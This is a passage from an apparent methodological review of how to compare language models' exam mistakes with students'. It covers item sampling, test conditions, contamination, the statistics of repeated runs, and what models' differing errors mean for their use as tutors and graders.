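In the safest design, researchers define a pool of questions, such as every multiple-choice question from ten years of a national physics exam, before they see any results. They draw questions from the pool at random and give the same ones to students and models. If they also use a filter, they report the results with and without it. Li recommends that benchmark makers publish the filtering rule, the models on the panel and each model's result on each question, so that others can reconstruct the selection.

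A formula that Li uses for pairs of models shows why the dropped items matter, and it works equally well for a student and a model. If a filter drops a share W of the pool, then

gap on the whole pool = (1 − W) × gap on the kept items + W × gap on the dropped items

In the opening example W is 0.8. The student leads by 80 points on the 200 kept items and trails by 20 points on the 800 dropped ones, all of which the model got right. The gap on the whole pool is 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 20 = 0. A reader who knows only the 80-point lead and W can work out that a 20-point deficit on the dropped items would cancel the lead.

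Researchers should also use different answers to select questions and to score them. For a model, they can find the questions it gets wrong in one set of runs and score it on those questions in another set. For students, they can use half of the class to identify the hard questions and report the results of the other half. *EuroExec* (2026), a set of business decision tasks, offers a partial solution. It accepted a question only if a model met at most 60% of the marking criteria on average over five attempts, which leaves less to luck than a single attempt would.

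The main drawback of random sampling is that it captures few of a strong model's mistakes. If a model misses 50 of 1,000 items, a random sample of 200 will include only about ten of them, too few to compare with students' mistakes. But researchers can easily run the model on the whole pool. They could then give students all 50 missed items and 150 random ones from the other 950, and combine the results on the two sets with weights of 5% and 95%. This gives them five times as many of the model's mistakes to study without making those mistakes look more common than they are.

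Experts can still sort the pool by skill before the draw, so that each skill gets enough items. The results then apply only to that pool, not to physics in general. Past exam papers contain only the items that an exam board chose to keep. Because the board prefers items that separate its own students, a random sample of past items will also tend to favor them.

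## What counts as the same test for a person and a model

A student and a model can answer the same questions and still take different tests. The student may have had scrap paper, a calculator and an hour, while the model had to reply at once with a single letter, or saw each question separately with no time limit. Some of these conditions change only the score, but others change which questions the model misses, and a researcher can then mistake their effect for a difference between models and students.

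### Answering at once or reasoning first

A student who gives only a letter on a multiple-choice test has usually had time to work out the answer. The closest equivalent for a model is to write out its reasoning before choosing, because it uses the text it writes as scrap paper. Some comparisons, including the one by Säuberli and colleagues on American school tests, have the model choose a letter without writing any reasoning first.

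A model asked for only the answer may still reason first. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 36 models both by asking for a direct answer and by forcing one. To force it, they wrote the answer's opening words into the model's reply and cut the model off after 16 tokens. Models that they only asked often reasoned anyway. Even when told not to show any working, 29 open models gave long answers a third of the time. On competition maths, an instruction to reason step by step raised the score of the most accurate model, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over its score when asked for a direct answer and by 16.0 points over its score when forced to give one. Two teams that both report asking for "only the answer" may therefore have given their models different tests. The length of the replies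 is an easy way to check whether a model reasoned.

Models with a separate reasoning phase are less sensitive to instructions about the form of their reply. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports results for eight of them on the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% on 1,037 older questions with a plain prompt and 98.6% when told to reply with a single letter, since it had reasoned before replying.

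Switching the reasoning phase off changed the pattern of errors more than the score. GPT-5 missed 47 of the 1,037 questions without reasoning and 12 with it, with only nine missed both times. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 missed 6% of the logical reasoning questions and 2.5% of the reading questions. With reasoning, it missed about 2% of each, so its apparent weakness in logic showed up only when reasoning was off. Both models are now old, but in any comparison with students, most of the mistakes a model makes when it answers at once may be a poor guide to the mistakes it makes when it works like a student.

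### The order of the options

In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), the small model Phi-3-mini had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off. It chose option A in all four orders of the options, so it gave the correct answer, "heat", in one order and "electrical", "solar" or "light" in the others. A researcher who used only one order would have recorded either that the model knew the answer or that it had one of three misconceptions about radiators.

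The effect of answer position on models' scores used to be large. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues moved all the correct answers in a large multiple-choice test to the same position. LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% when they were all at A and 41.2% when they were all at D.

In 2026, Ku found that shuffling the answer options had almost no effect on strong models. It changed whether GPT-5 was right on only five of the 1,037 questions. For the smallest model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it did so on 308, although the score moved only from 56.7% to 57.5%. Ku attributes the small model's changes to random variation, which is plausible because the model chose the letters about equally often and gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 35% of questions. So a weak model can get nearly the same score while missing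 different questions.

Shuffling the answer options has had mixed effects on other tests. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) found changes of less than one point on medical questions, while *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that most reasoning models scored lower on a set of difficult science questions. On questions with several correct options, all three models in *SATA-BENCH* (2025) did worse. The usual remedy is to average over several orders, as Säuberli and colleagues did. Removing the option letters is a poor substitute because it lowers accuracy, by 7.0 points on one test that *GYROval* (2026) cites. Students saw only the printed order, so the model's result in that order is worth reporting too.

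### Pictures, descriptions and translations

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave models 480 puzzles in two formats. Each puzzle shows how some coloured grids change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People saw the puzzles as images and solved 73%. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% when digits stood for the colours, but only 5.6% when it saw images, as people did.

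The digits also led to mistakes that someone looking at colours could not make. In one puzzle, the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from the digits, produced a rule that removed the two smallest shapes and broke ties by the numerical value of their colours.

A written description of a diagram raises a similar problem, because whoever writes it decides which details matter, and deciding this may be part of what the question tests. Giving the model a screenshot avoids this. It also lets researchers check whether a model fails because a picture is present or because it has to interpret the picture. Kortemeyer and colleagues found that GPT-4o struggled when it had to interpret a picture. When the picture was unnecessary, it got 79% of items right, almost the same as on items with no picture, so the presence of a picture was not the problem.

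Translation can change the test too, as the word "comoving" did for GPT-5.2. On the Force Concept Inventory, GPT-4o scored 74% in Portuguese and Polish but 20% in Punjabi, the score expected from guessing among five options. Kortemeyer's team could not judge the quality of most translations, so the low score could reflect the model's weak Punjabi, a poor translation, or both. Either way, the Punjabi score is a poor basis for comparing the model's understanding of physics with that of students who took the test in English.

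### Whole exams, time limits and tools

Students usually get a whole exam at once. *QSTN* (2025), a toolkit for giving questionnaires to models, can present all the questions together, ask each one in a new conversation, or ask them one at a time in the same conversation. The Trento team sent GPT-5.2 one screenshot per prompt, while Zeinfeld and colleagues uploaded their chemistry test as a single file.

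Putting several questions in one prompt can help a model. In *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025), putting 15 questions in each prompt cut the tokens a model processed and wrote from about 3,800 per question to 840, and accuracy rose. When given a single question, the model sometimes found the answer early and then kept rechecking it until the connection timed out.

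A small change in the score can hide a larger change in the mistakes. In *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026), a Qwen model made 952 decisions about patients, first one per prompt and then in batches. Batching corrected 48 errors and introduced 27, so 75 decisions changed between right and wrong while accuracy rose by about two points. The researchers ran each version once and note that ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the changes.

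Few reports say how long people had. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for models that read images and found that 49 gave a human baseline, but only one of those stated a time limit. The time allowed can change who scores higher. In *PaperBench* (2025), where people and OpenAI's o1 tried to reproduce published AI research, o1 was ahead at first, but people overtook it after 24 hours. That 48-hour project is very different from a school exam, but a student who runs out of time on the last five questions also makes mistakes that a model with no time limit would not make.

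Tools matter most where they make up for a weakness. Access to Python raised o3's score on the image puzzles from 5.6% to 29.2%, because o3 could use image-processing software to read the grids. On the digit version, its score barely changed (77.1% without Python and 75.6% with it). A calculator should matter on an arithmetic item but not on the ball item. Web access is riskier, because a search may return the answer key of a published exam. People's tools need to be reported too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses one set of human baselines in which participants had eight hours and could use AI tools, which may have raised the human scores.

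### Unanswered questions

The free version of ChatGPT left 12 of the 46 Korean maths items unconfirmed. Its score is 70% if those items count as errors and 94% if they are excluded.

Kortemeyer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it named no valid option, including when GPT-4o said none of the options was correct. This affected only 0.6% of replies. In another 0.4%, the model gave the label of a scenario in the drawing, such as "IV", instead of the option's letter. The team corrected these by hand, whereas an automatic marker would have counted them as physics mistakes.

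Unusable replies may sometimes account for nearly the whole result. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5 was right 3% of the time at labelling texts positive or negative without reasoning first, and concludes that the model cannot do the task without reasoning. But guessing would be right about half the time, so a score of 3% suggests that most replies contained no usable label, even though the researchers tried three versions of the instruction to rule out a formatting problem.

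The safest way to compare error profiles is to record unanswered questions as a separate category, because when a model gives no answer, it has selected no distractor to compare with the students' choices.

### Why 120 answer sheets are not 120 students

Zeinfeld's team ran six chatbots 20 times each and treated the results as 120 respondents. But runs of one model resemble one another even more than classmates do. If N runs of one model have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth

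N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent respondents. If ρ is 0.9, 20 runs are worth 20 / 18.1, or 1.1, and six models give a total of 6.6, or about seven. More runs would hardly help, because the total can never exceed 6 / 0.9, or 6.7. If half of the answers to an item are right, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points for 120 independent respondents and nearly 40 for seven.

A correlation of 0.9 is high but realistic. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models each judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference solution. On the main set of items, the correlations between a model's repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. At 0.50, the 120 answer sheets would be equivalent to about 11 independent respondents.

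Seven may still be too many, because that count assumes the six chatbots are independent. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models' judgements were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. This calculation treats all agreement as dependence, including agreement on correct answers, so it overstates how similar the models' mistakes are. But Kim and colleagues found that models also tend to agree when they are wrong, especially if they come from the same company.

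Lin (2025) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a language model is neither an individual participant nor a population of varied individuals, so researchers cannot simply borrow statistical methods designed for either. They should choose what to count based on the claim they want to make.

Runs are the right unit for a claim about one version of a model, with one prompt and one set of items. GPT-5.2 missed the Trento drone item in all 30 runs, which is enough to be 95% confident that it would miss that screenshot at least 90% of the time. We can't infer from those runs whether Claude would miss it too.

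Researchers need to test a model with several prompts before claiming that it behaves the same way regardless of wording. Lin cites a study in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences of GPT models. Running the test a thousand times with only one pair of labels would not have revealed this. Ariel and colleagues randomly selected 24 prompt templates and averaged each model's results over them.

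For a claim about language models in general, the unit of analysis is the model, or the model family if related models behave alike. Ariel's team checked whether their results depended on a few families by resampling whole families instead of single models. A similar check for the chatbot study could leave out each company's two chatbots in turn and test whether the same items still stand out. With only three companies, it would be rough, but it would show whether one company's chatbots were responsible for a result.

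*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning study size the same way, by counting independent units instead of answers.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It raises scores and distorts the error profile. If a model would miss 20 of 100 items, spread evenly over the test, but has memorized the answers to 50 items that were published online, it will miss only ten, all among the unpublished items. Its score rises from 80% to 90%, and its mistakes partly reflect which items were published. If the published half contains the classic misconception items, the model will seem not to have those misconceptions.

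A model whose training data included a test and its answers may reproduce errors in the answer key, which would earn it marks on questions where a well-informed student loses them.

The cleanest test is to write new items, as the Trento team did, but a model may do worse on them simply because they are harder. Haimes and colleagues dealt with this by writing new questions to match one category of TruthfulQA and checking that the two sets were equivalent. Models trained before TruthfulQA came out did about equally well on both sets, although the margins of error were 3 to 8 points. When people saw two original questions and one new one, they picked out the new one 31% of the time, slightly less often than by chance. Among 20 more recent models, all from 2024 or earlier, some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones, and GPT-4 scored 11 points higher.

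Rewording published items is cheaper, but it can change their difficulty as well as disguise them. Another approach is to compare items from before and after the end of a model's training data, using students to allow for differences in difficulty:

inflation = (model's score on old items − model's score on new items) − (students' score on old items − students' score on new items)

If a model scores 95% on old exams and 85% on a new one, while students score 65% and 60%, the estimated inflation in the model's old-exam score is 10 − 5 = 5 points. This assumes that a harder exam lowers the model's and the students' scores by the same number of points, which may not hold when one of those scores is near 100%.

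Ku compared the 1,037 older questions with 77 from April 2025, which were too recent to be in any of the models' training data. The strong models' scores on the two sets differed by less than three points, and Ku takes this as reasonable evidence against memorisation. But these models had little room to score higher on the old questions. GPT-5 missed one of the 77 new questions, so even perfect recall of the old ones could have raised its score by only about one point. Two small models had more room to score higher. One did equally well on both sets, and the other scored 53% on the new questions and 63% on the old ones. Ku considers that gap noise, because the second model's score on the new questions ranged from 53% to 70% depending on the prompt.

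Students also practise on past papers, so a model that has learned from them is not necessarily cheating. A fair comparison would train the model on old exams and then test it on a new one, as happens with students. Testing it on the old exams is more like letting a student study the paper and its answer key in advance. Even then, the student would probably forget some of the answers and would be very unlikely to have seen every paper from the past 30 years.

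### Equal conditions or best conditions

Researchers disagree about whether people and models should take a test under the same conditions or under the conditions that suit each best. Burnell and colleagues favour equal conditions, including the same worked examples, which rules out different treatment as the cause of a gap in the scores.

One objection is that identical conditions can make different demands on a person and a model. A student who must answer with one letter can think first, but a model that must produce the letter immediately cannot write out its reasoning. People can easily read an image of a coloured grid, but o3 could solve most of the puzzles only when the grids were given as digits. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) adds that psychologists accept that a knowledgeable student may fail through anxiety, but researchers seldom consider that a model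 might score poorly despite having the ability being tested. Lin gives an example from tests of whether models understand what other people know. GPT-4 would not commit to an answer when asked directly whether a character knew something, but it answered correctly when asked which possibility was more likely.

Unequal treatment can also favour people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants sometimes get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while the model gets only the question. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that AI benchmarks have the opposite problem, because developers work hard to improve their systems while the human participants get little training or pay.

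Testing a model under its best conditions has no natural stopping point. A researcher can try 50 prompts and keep the one with the highest score, whereas the students sat the exam once. Some of the winning prompt's advantage will be luck. Equal conditions are not always possible either. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off, so nobody can make them answer as quickly as a student who guesses in the last minute.

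Testing a model under the same conditions as students shows how its answers would compare with the class's if it sat the exam in a student's place. This is the natural choice for comparing error profiles, because the published data on how many students got each item right and which wrong options they chose were collected under exam conditions. Testing the model and the student under the best conditions for each shows whether either can solve the item at all.

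Testing both students and models under best conditions also makes it easier to find out whether they share wrong ideas about a subject. With extra time and a chance to check their work, students would correct many slips but few misconceptions. For example, most students who answered "zero" on the ball item would probably give the same answer after a second look. A model that could reason at length, and that got the diagram in a form it could read, would make fewer mistakes caused by misreading. The mistakes that remained on both sides would be more likely to come from wrong ideas about physics.

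## What the differences mean for using models as tutors

A tutor needs to solve a problem, foresee where a student is likely to go wrong, and recognise the idea behind a wrong answer. On the ball item, that means choosing the right option, expecting many students to answer "zero", and seeing the misconception behind that answer. Strong models can now solve most school problems, but they fail different items from students, often for different reasons, so their own mistakes are a poor guide to a student's.

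A teacher's ability to predict students' mistakes seems to matter for learning. Chen, Sonnert, Sadler and Sunbury (2020), cited in *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026), studied high-school life-science teachers and found that students improved more on an item if their teacher could name its most common wrong answer. This is a correlation, and teachers who know their students' misconceptions may also teach better in other ways.

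### Rating how hard a question is for students

A tutor that misjudges difficulty sets exercises that are too hard or too easy. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models the correct answers to items from the US medical licensing exam, the Cambridge English reading exams and two sections of the SAT, a US college admission test, and asked them to rate each item's difficulty. The rank correlation between the models' ratings and the items' difficulty for real test-takers averaged only 0.28, with 0.41 on SAT maths and 0.13 on the medical exam. GPT-4.1 did best, averaging 0.44. GPT-5 solved more of the items but reached only 0.34.

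Items that are hard for people are often trivial for models, a problem Li and colleagues call the curse of knowledge. Among the third of medical items that were hardest for people, 70% were solved by more than 90% of the models. Telling a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its score by less than one percentage point.

They also conclude that models' right and wrong answers are an even worse guide to human difficulty than the models' difficulty ratings. Their figures don't show this for a typical model. They ranked the items by difficulty using all the models' pooled answers, and this ranking had an average correlation of 0.28 with the human one. The average model's ratings had the same correlation, and only the better models' ratings had a higher one.

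The researchers also concluded that models lack insight into their own limits, because the models rated the items they missed only slightly harder than those they solved. But the researchers had given the models the answers and asked how hard the items were for students. A model whose mistakes differ from students' could rate every item's difficulty for students perfectly and still show no link between its ratings and its own mistakes.

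Li and colleagues improved the models' ratings by averaging each model's ratings over four prompts, three of which told it to act as a weak, average or strong student. The average correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's rose from 0.34 to 0.47. No single role helped reliably, so the gain probably comes from averaging out noise, as the researchers say, rather than from successfully imitating students.

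Models also tend to rate items as easier than they are. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) compared the ratings of ten models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, with the official difficulty of 1,031 items from ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam. The models systematically underestimated the difficulty, and even the best only moderately matched the official order of the items from easy to hard.

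The order is more informative than the underestimate, which partly depends on the scale. Brant and colleagues converted the official difficulty b to a scale from 1 to 10:

rating = 1 + 9 × (b + 3) / 6

An item with b = 0, which suits a candidate of average ability, has a rating of 5.5. A model that rates such an item 4 would seem to underestimate difficulty even if it ranked all the items perfectly. A simple correction can remove a constant bias like this, but it cannot fix errors in the ranking.

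The models' difficulty ratings were worse on items with pictures, which the models saw only as written descriptions. Mentioning the students' background in the prompt changed the ratings only slightly, and not consistently. This is a problem for tutoring, because a tutor has to judge what each student will find hard.

Newer models still struggle to judge how difficult test items are. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had models sort 1,443 reading and writing items into easy, medium and hard. GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty and did worse than the older GPT-4.1. The items appear to be largely the same SAT items that Li and colleagues used, so the study is more a check with newer models than an independent confirmation. ConvBERT, a small language model trained on items whose difficulty was known from past students' results, did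 slightly better than GPT-4.1 at its best setting. That lead could be chance, since the test set had 217 items, but the small model's performance shows how useful past students' results are.

### Predicting a student's mistake

A tutor needs to know which mistakes students will make on an exercise as well as how hard it is. Worden's team tested whether language models can predict these mistakes, using data from ASSISTments, an online platform for school maths. They showed four open models 236 multiple-choice items with the correct answer marked, and asked which wrong option students choose most often. The best model, Qwen3-Next-80B, was right 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% by chance. Its lead over chance was larger on items with three wrong options (50.3% against 33.3%). On items with four wrong options, only one of the models did as well as chance.

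These results somewhat understate the models' ability. An item was included if it had at least ten answers and at least one was wrong, so the "most common" mistake was sometimes made by only one or two students. Even a perfect forecaster would fail to predict some of those mistakes.

The models did worse when Worden and colleagues asked which wrong option students choose least often. Three of the four scored below chance, and Qwen with reasoning switched on was right only 20.5% of the time. So a model that writes practice questions may include wrong options that tempt nobody, without any sign that it has done so.

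Predicting a particular student's answers was harder still. The researchers gave the models the histories of 500 students, each with at least 50 earlier answers, and asked whether the student would succeed on a new problem. The best model was right 56.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% for always predicting success. Llama 3.3 70B nearly always predicted success, so it identified only 12.6% of the failures, and a tutor with this bias would offer help too late.

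When a student's answer was wrong, no model predicted that exact answer more than 13.5% of the time. Most of the problems required a typed answer, which allows many different wrong answers. But the models also seem to have made little use of the information about each student, since increasing the history from 50 to 400 earlier answers hardly improved their predictions of whether the student would answer correctly.

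### Choosing a question that shows who has understood

Tutors also need questions that distinguish students who understand a topic from those who don't. Worden's team showed the models pairs of problems and asked which problem in each pair did this better. All four models did worse than guessing, answering between 31.1% and 46.9% correctly.

A model that scores well below 50% is following a rule that tends to favor the wrong answer. If every answer from the weakest model, GPT-OSS-120B, had been reversed, it would have been right 68.9% of the time. Worden and colleagues suspect that the models assume harder problems are better at separating stronger students from weaker ones, but a problem that nearly everyone misses does little to separate them.

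In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in reading. They tested 42 models with four prompts each on 793 Cambridge English items. Items on the harder exams here discriminated less between students, so the researchers compared items only within the same exam level. The median correlation between predicted and real discrimination was 0.012, and the best of the 168 combinations of model and prompt reached 0.172. Showing GPT-5.5 four solved examples taught it the typical values at each level, but its average correlation within a level fell from 0.103 to 0.038.

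Chen and colleagues got better results with an indirect method. They had the models answer the items, treated each combination of model and prompt as a test-taker, and computed each item's discrimination from the answers, much as for students. These estimates had a correlation of 0.231 with the real values, which is still too weak for choosing diagnostic questions. The information came mainly from differences between strong and weak models, and prompts asking for a low, medium or high level of English contributed little.

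### Models posing as students

Developers use simulated students to test tutoring software and practice questions before real students see them. The simulation fails if the model makes too few mistakes, or makes them where real students wouldn't.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 items from the American school tests for grades 4, 8 and 12. They placed each model on the pupils' ability scale, where the average pupil is at the 50th percentile. When not told to imitate a pupil, the models were on average about 33 to 41 percentile points from the 50th percentile in maths, mostly because strong models scored far above it. Some weak models, such as Llama 2 13B, came closer by accident.

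The researchers then told the models to answer as an average pupil in a given grade. Their most detailed prompt told the model to judge whether such a pupil would solve the item, then give the right answer if so and the most plausible wrong answer if not. The prompts changed the scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched average pupils across both subjects and all three grades.

Even a model at the 50th percentile might miss different questions from the students at that percentile. Kochmar told Sparks (2025), in *How AI Simulations Match Up to Real Students—and Why It Matters*, that simulated students "fail in different ways than humans". An ability percentile is not enough to test this claim, because it doesn't show which wrong answers a model gave.

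*Take Out Your Calculators* did look at the wrong answers. For each of 631 maths items from the same testing programme, the researchers had models play a class of up to 300 pupils, a quarter of them "below basic" and 15% "advanced". When they averaged the three best models, all from Google's Gemma family, the share of simulated pupils who were right correlated with the real share at 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. The researchers picked those three based on their results on these items, which inflates the correlations a little, but averaging all ten models still gave 0.72 to 0.74.

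Asking the same models directly what percentage of pupils would solve each item produced correlations close to zero. Models that were better at maths were worse at simulating pupils. Llama 3.3 70B, which solved 92% of the items when not playing a pupil, simulated pupils relatively poorly, while the much weaker Gemma models simulated them best.

The simulated classes were far less accurate about which mistakes pupils make. Their most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only 31% to 47% of the items, depending on the model. Chance is 33% with three wrong options, not the 25% the paper gives, which counts the right answer as a possible pick. The weakest results were therefore no better than guessing. These simulations could help a tutor choose the next exercise, but not decide which misunderstanding to prepare for.

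More detailed instructions can improve the simulation. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* told models which of five skills in subtracting fractions, such as borrowing from a whole number, each simulated student had mastered. It then compared the results with those of 536 real students on 15 items. In the best of eight set-ups, which used Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning, the rank correlation between simulated and real item difficulty was 0.24 without skill profiles, 0.86 with random profiles, and 0.90 when each profile was as common as it was among the real students.

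Much of that gain may come from dividing the test into skills. If each simulated student has a 50% chance of having each skill, and a model follows its instructions exactly, half of the students will solve an item that needs one skill, and an eighth will solve an item that needs three. The model then only has to work out which skills each item needs. This is useful, but few school subjects divide into skills as neatly as fraction subtraction, and the study scored answers only as right or wrong.

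The best evidence that models can invent realistic mistakes comes from programming. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues asked five models to write faulty solutions to 37 beginners' problems, for which they also had more than 74,000 different faulty programs by students. Two of the researchers then judged 401 programs without knowing which were by students and which by Claude Sonnet 4. They concluded that the model's errors were functionally indistinguishable from the students' errors.

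A realistic mistake isn't necessarily a common one, though. The study also measured how close each invented program was to the most similar of about 2,000 real programs for the same problem, so an error that only one student made would count as a close match. The invented errors were less like real ones on the problems students struggled with most, where a tutor most needs to know which errors to expect.

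### Simulated students who give up their mistakes too easily

A simulated student may make the same mistake as a real student but respond differently to teaching. Suppose a student calculates 182 − 125 = 63 because they subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column. Explaining how to borrow from the tens should help, but explaining some other rule should not, because it leaves the misconception in place.

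Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether simulated students respond in this way. They told seven models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, without naming the misconception behind it. The models then received one of three kinds of feedback, which explained the real misconception, explained a different one from the same area of maths, or said only that the answer was wrong. The selective flip score measures how much more often the right explanation leads to the correct answer:

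score = F(right explanation) − ½ × [F(wrong explanation) + F(no explanation)]

where F is the share of cases in which the simulated student switches to the correct answer. It is 1 if only the right explanation works and 0 if the content makes no difference. The table shows four of the models on arithmetic problems.

| Model | Right explanation | Wrong explanation | No explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
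| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The models corrected themselves almost regardless of the feedback's content. Do and colleagues conclude that any sign of an error leads the models to solve the problem again. Models that solved more problems unaided also had lower scores. A tutoring program tested on GPT-OSS-120B would therefore seem successful even if it only told students to try again.

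The study did not include real students for comparison. Some students will find a slip themselves when told only that their answer is wrong, so a realistic score would be below 1. It would probably be well above 0.02, because a misconception by definition persists after this feedback.

Training can reduce the problem. Do and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on examples of students who changed their answer only after the right explanation. Its score rose by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.25 on real multiple-choice questions from Eedi, a maths learning platform. Part of the improvement remained when they trained on one set and tested on the other.

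The same study has some evidence that models can recognise the idea behind a wrong answer. In one version, the models first had to explain how the wrong answer was reached. The stronger models often gave coherent reasoning that fitted the actual misconception, without being told what it was. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged this reasoning, so people need to check the result. It suggests that models are better at explaining a mistake they can see than at predicting one. Human tutors also find explaining easier, and they can ask a follow-up question to tell a misconception from a slip.

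### Mistakes in the feedback itself

Models also make mistakes when they teach. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* examined the feedback that GPT-4, now a very old model, gave 70 students at the University of Munich on a 38-task mock statistics exam. GPT-4 had the lecturers' solutions, so it did not need to solve the tasks. Two of the researchers checked all 2,389 pieces of feedback and found errors in 167 (7%).

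Students who needed help were more likely to get faulty feedback. GPT-4 made 137 errors in responding to about 1,240 wrong or incomplete answers (about 11%) and 30 in responding to about 1,150 correct ones (about 3%).

The most common kinds of error had little to do with typical student misconceptions:

| What went wrong | Pieces of feedback |
|---|---|
| Used an earlier table instead of the new one when finding quartiles | 34 |
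| Treated a yes/no variable (any children in the household) as a number of children | 30 |
| Showed one formula for the chi-squared statistic and explained another | 14 |
| Rejected 0.3021 euros because the model solution said 30 cents | 10 |
| Confused ordinal data, which have an order, with nominal data, which do not | 8 |

Many of these errors come from losing track of the task, much like GPT-5.2's errors on the Trento drawings. The researchers worry most about fluent but wrong explanations of a concept, because a student is unlikely to notice them. A student can more easily see that 0.3021 euros is about 30 cents, though someone unsure of the answer might still be put off.

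The errors were also concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-4 made none on 13 of the 38 tasks, while two tasks accounted for 64 of the 167 errors. On the quartile task, almost half the class received the same wrong information. A repeated error like this is worse than a human tutor's occasional mistake because it misinforms so many students, but it is easier to catch. A lecturer who read five randomly chosen pieces of feedback on that task would have had a 97% chance of seeing the error.

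Students' opinions are a poor check on whether feedback is correct. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% called the feedback rather or very useful, even though students had received an average of more than two pieces with an error.

### What a trial of learning can show

Counting errors on test questions does not show whether students learn from a model. To find that out, researchers have to compare students who receive feedback from a model with students who receive it from a teacher or receive none. The Munich team's review of earlier research cites Makransky and colleagues (2025) as evidence that a model's feedback can improve students' performance compared with no feedback, but that human feedback still works better.

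A comparison like this measures the overall effect of the feedback, including its errors. It cannot show whether teachers did better because their mistakes are more like students', because they foresee misconceptions, or because students pay more attention to a person.

It can also miss the harm from faulty feedback. Suppose that correct feedback raises a student's chance of solving a similar problem later by 10 percentage points, and that faulty feedback lowers it by 10. If 11% of the feedback is faulty, as it was for wrong answers in Munich, the average gain is

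0.89 × 10 − 0.11 × 10 = 7.8 points

The trial would show a clear benefit, even though one student in nine was worse off. With 500 students in each group and a single test question that half of them get right, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the trial could not distinguish a 7.8-point gain from the 10-point gain that flawless feedback would have produced. Researchers would have to record which students received faulty feedback and track their results separately.

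### A tutor that does not share the student's mistake

The differences between models and students may be good news for tutoring. A model with the same misconceptions as its students would confirm them. The chatbots that took the chemistry test did well on the items where a misconception tempts students, which is where students most need a tutor who doesn't share it.

For a strong model, though, most of this benefit comes from its high score, and it matters little whether the model and the student miss different questions. Suppose a student misses 40 of 100 questions and the model misses five. If the model's five mistakes are all among the student's 40, it can correct the other 35. If they are all on questions the student got right, it can correct all 40 but may lead the student to change five right answers to wrong ones. A student who always accepts the model's answer gets 95 questions right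 in both cases.

The differences between a student's mistakes and a model's help only if the student sometimes disagrees with the model. A student who is sure of an answer, and keeps it when the model gives a different one, can score higher than the model's 95. If they share a mistake, the student won't notice it by comparing answers. The hopeful view therefore depends on whether students push back, and weaker students, who have more to gain from a tutor, probably have less confidence to do so.

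The argument also assumes that hearing the right answer is enough. A student may accept that the ball's acceleration is 9.8 m/s² downward and still believe that an object at rest has no acceleration. That student would then miss the next question, about a pendulum at the end of its swing. The tutor has to recognise the mistaken belief to correct it. Models seem better at recognising it after the student has answered than at predicting the mistake, so the hopeful view is more convincing for a conversation about a student's own work than for a program that chooses exercises or warns of mistakes in advance.

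The case for using models as tutors is least convincing for exercises with drawings. Most of the Trento students answered the drone item correctly, and GPT-5.2 as a tutor would have marked them wrong. A teacher can easily find such stable mistakes beforehand by running the model several times on each exercise that has an answer key, and can then remove any exercise the model gets wrong even once.

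## What the differences mean for using models as graders

A simple program can mark a multiple-choice exam from an answer key. Models are more useful for marking written answers, where the grader has to judge reasoning that the key does not spell out. The grader's own mistakes can then affect the mark, as can misjudging how much a half-right answer is worth.

### How a grader's mistake becomes a wrong mark

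Suppose a model grades without a key. It solves the question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own.

| | Student's answer is right | Student's answer is wrong |
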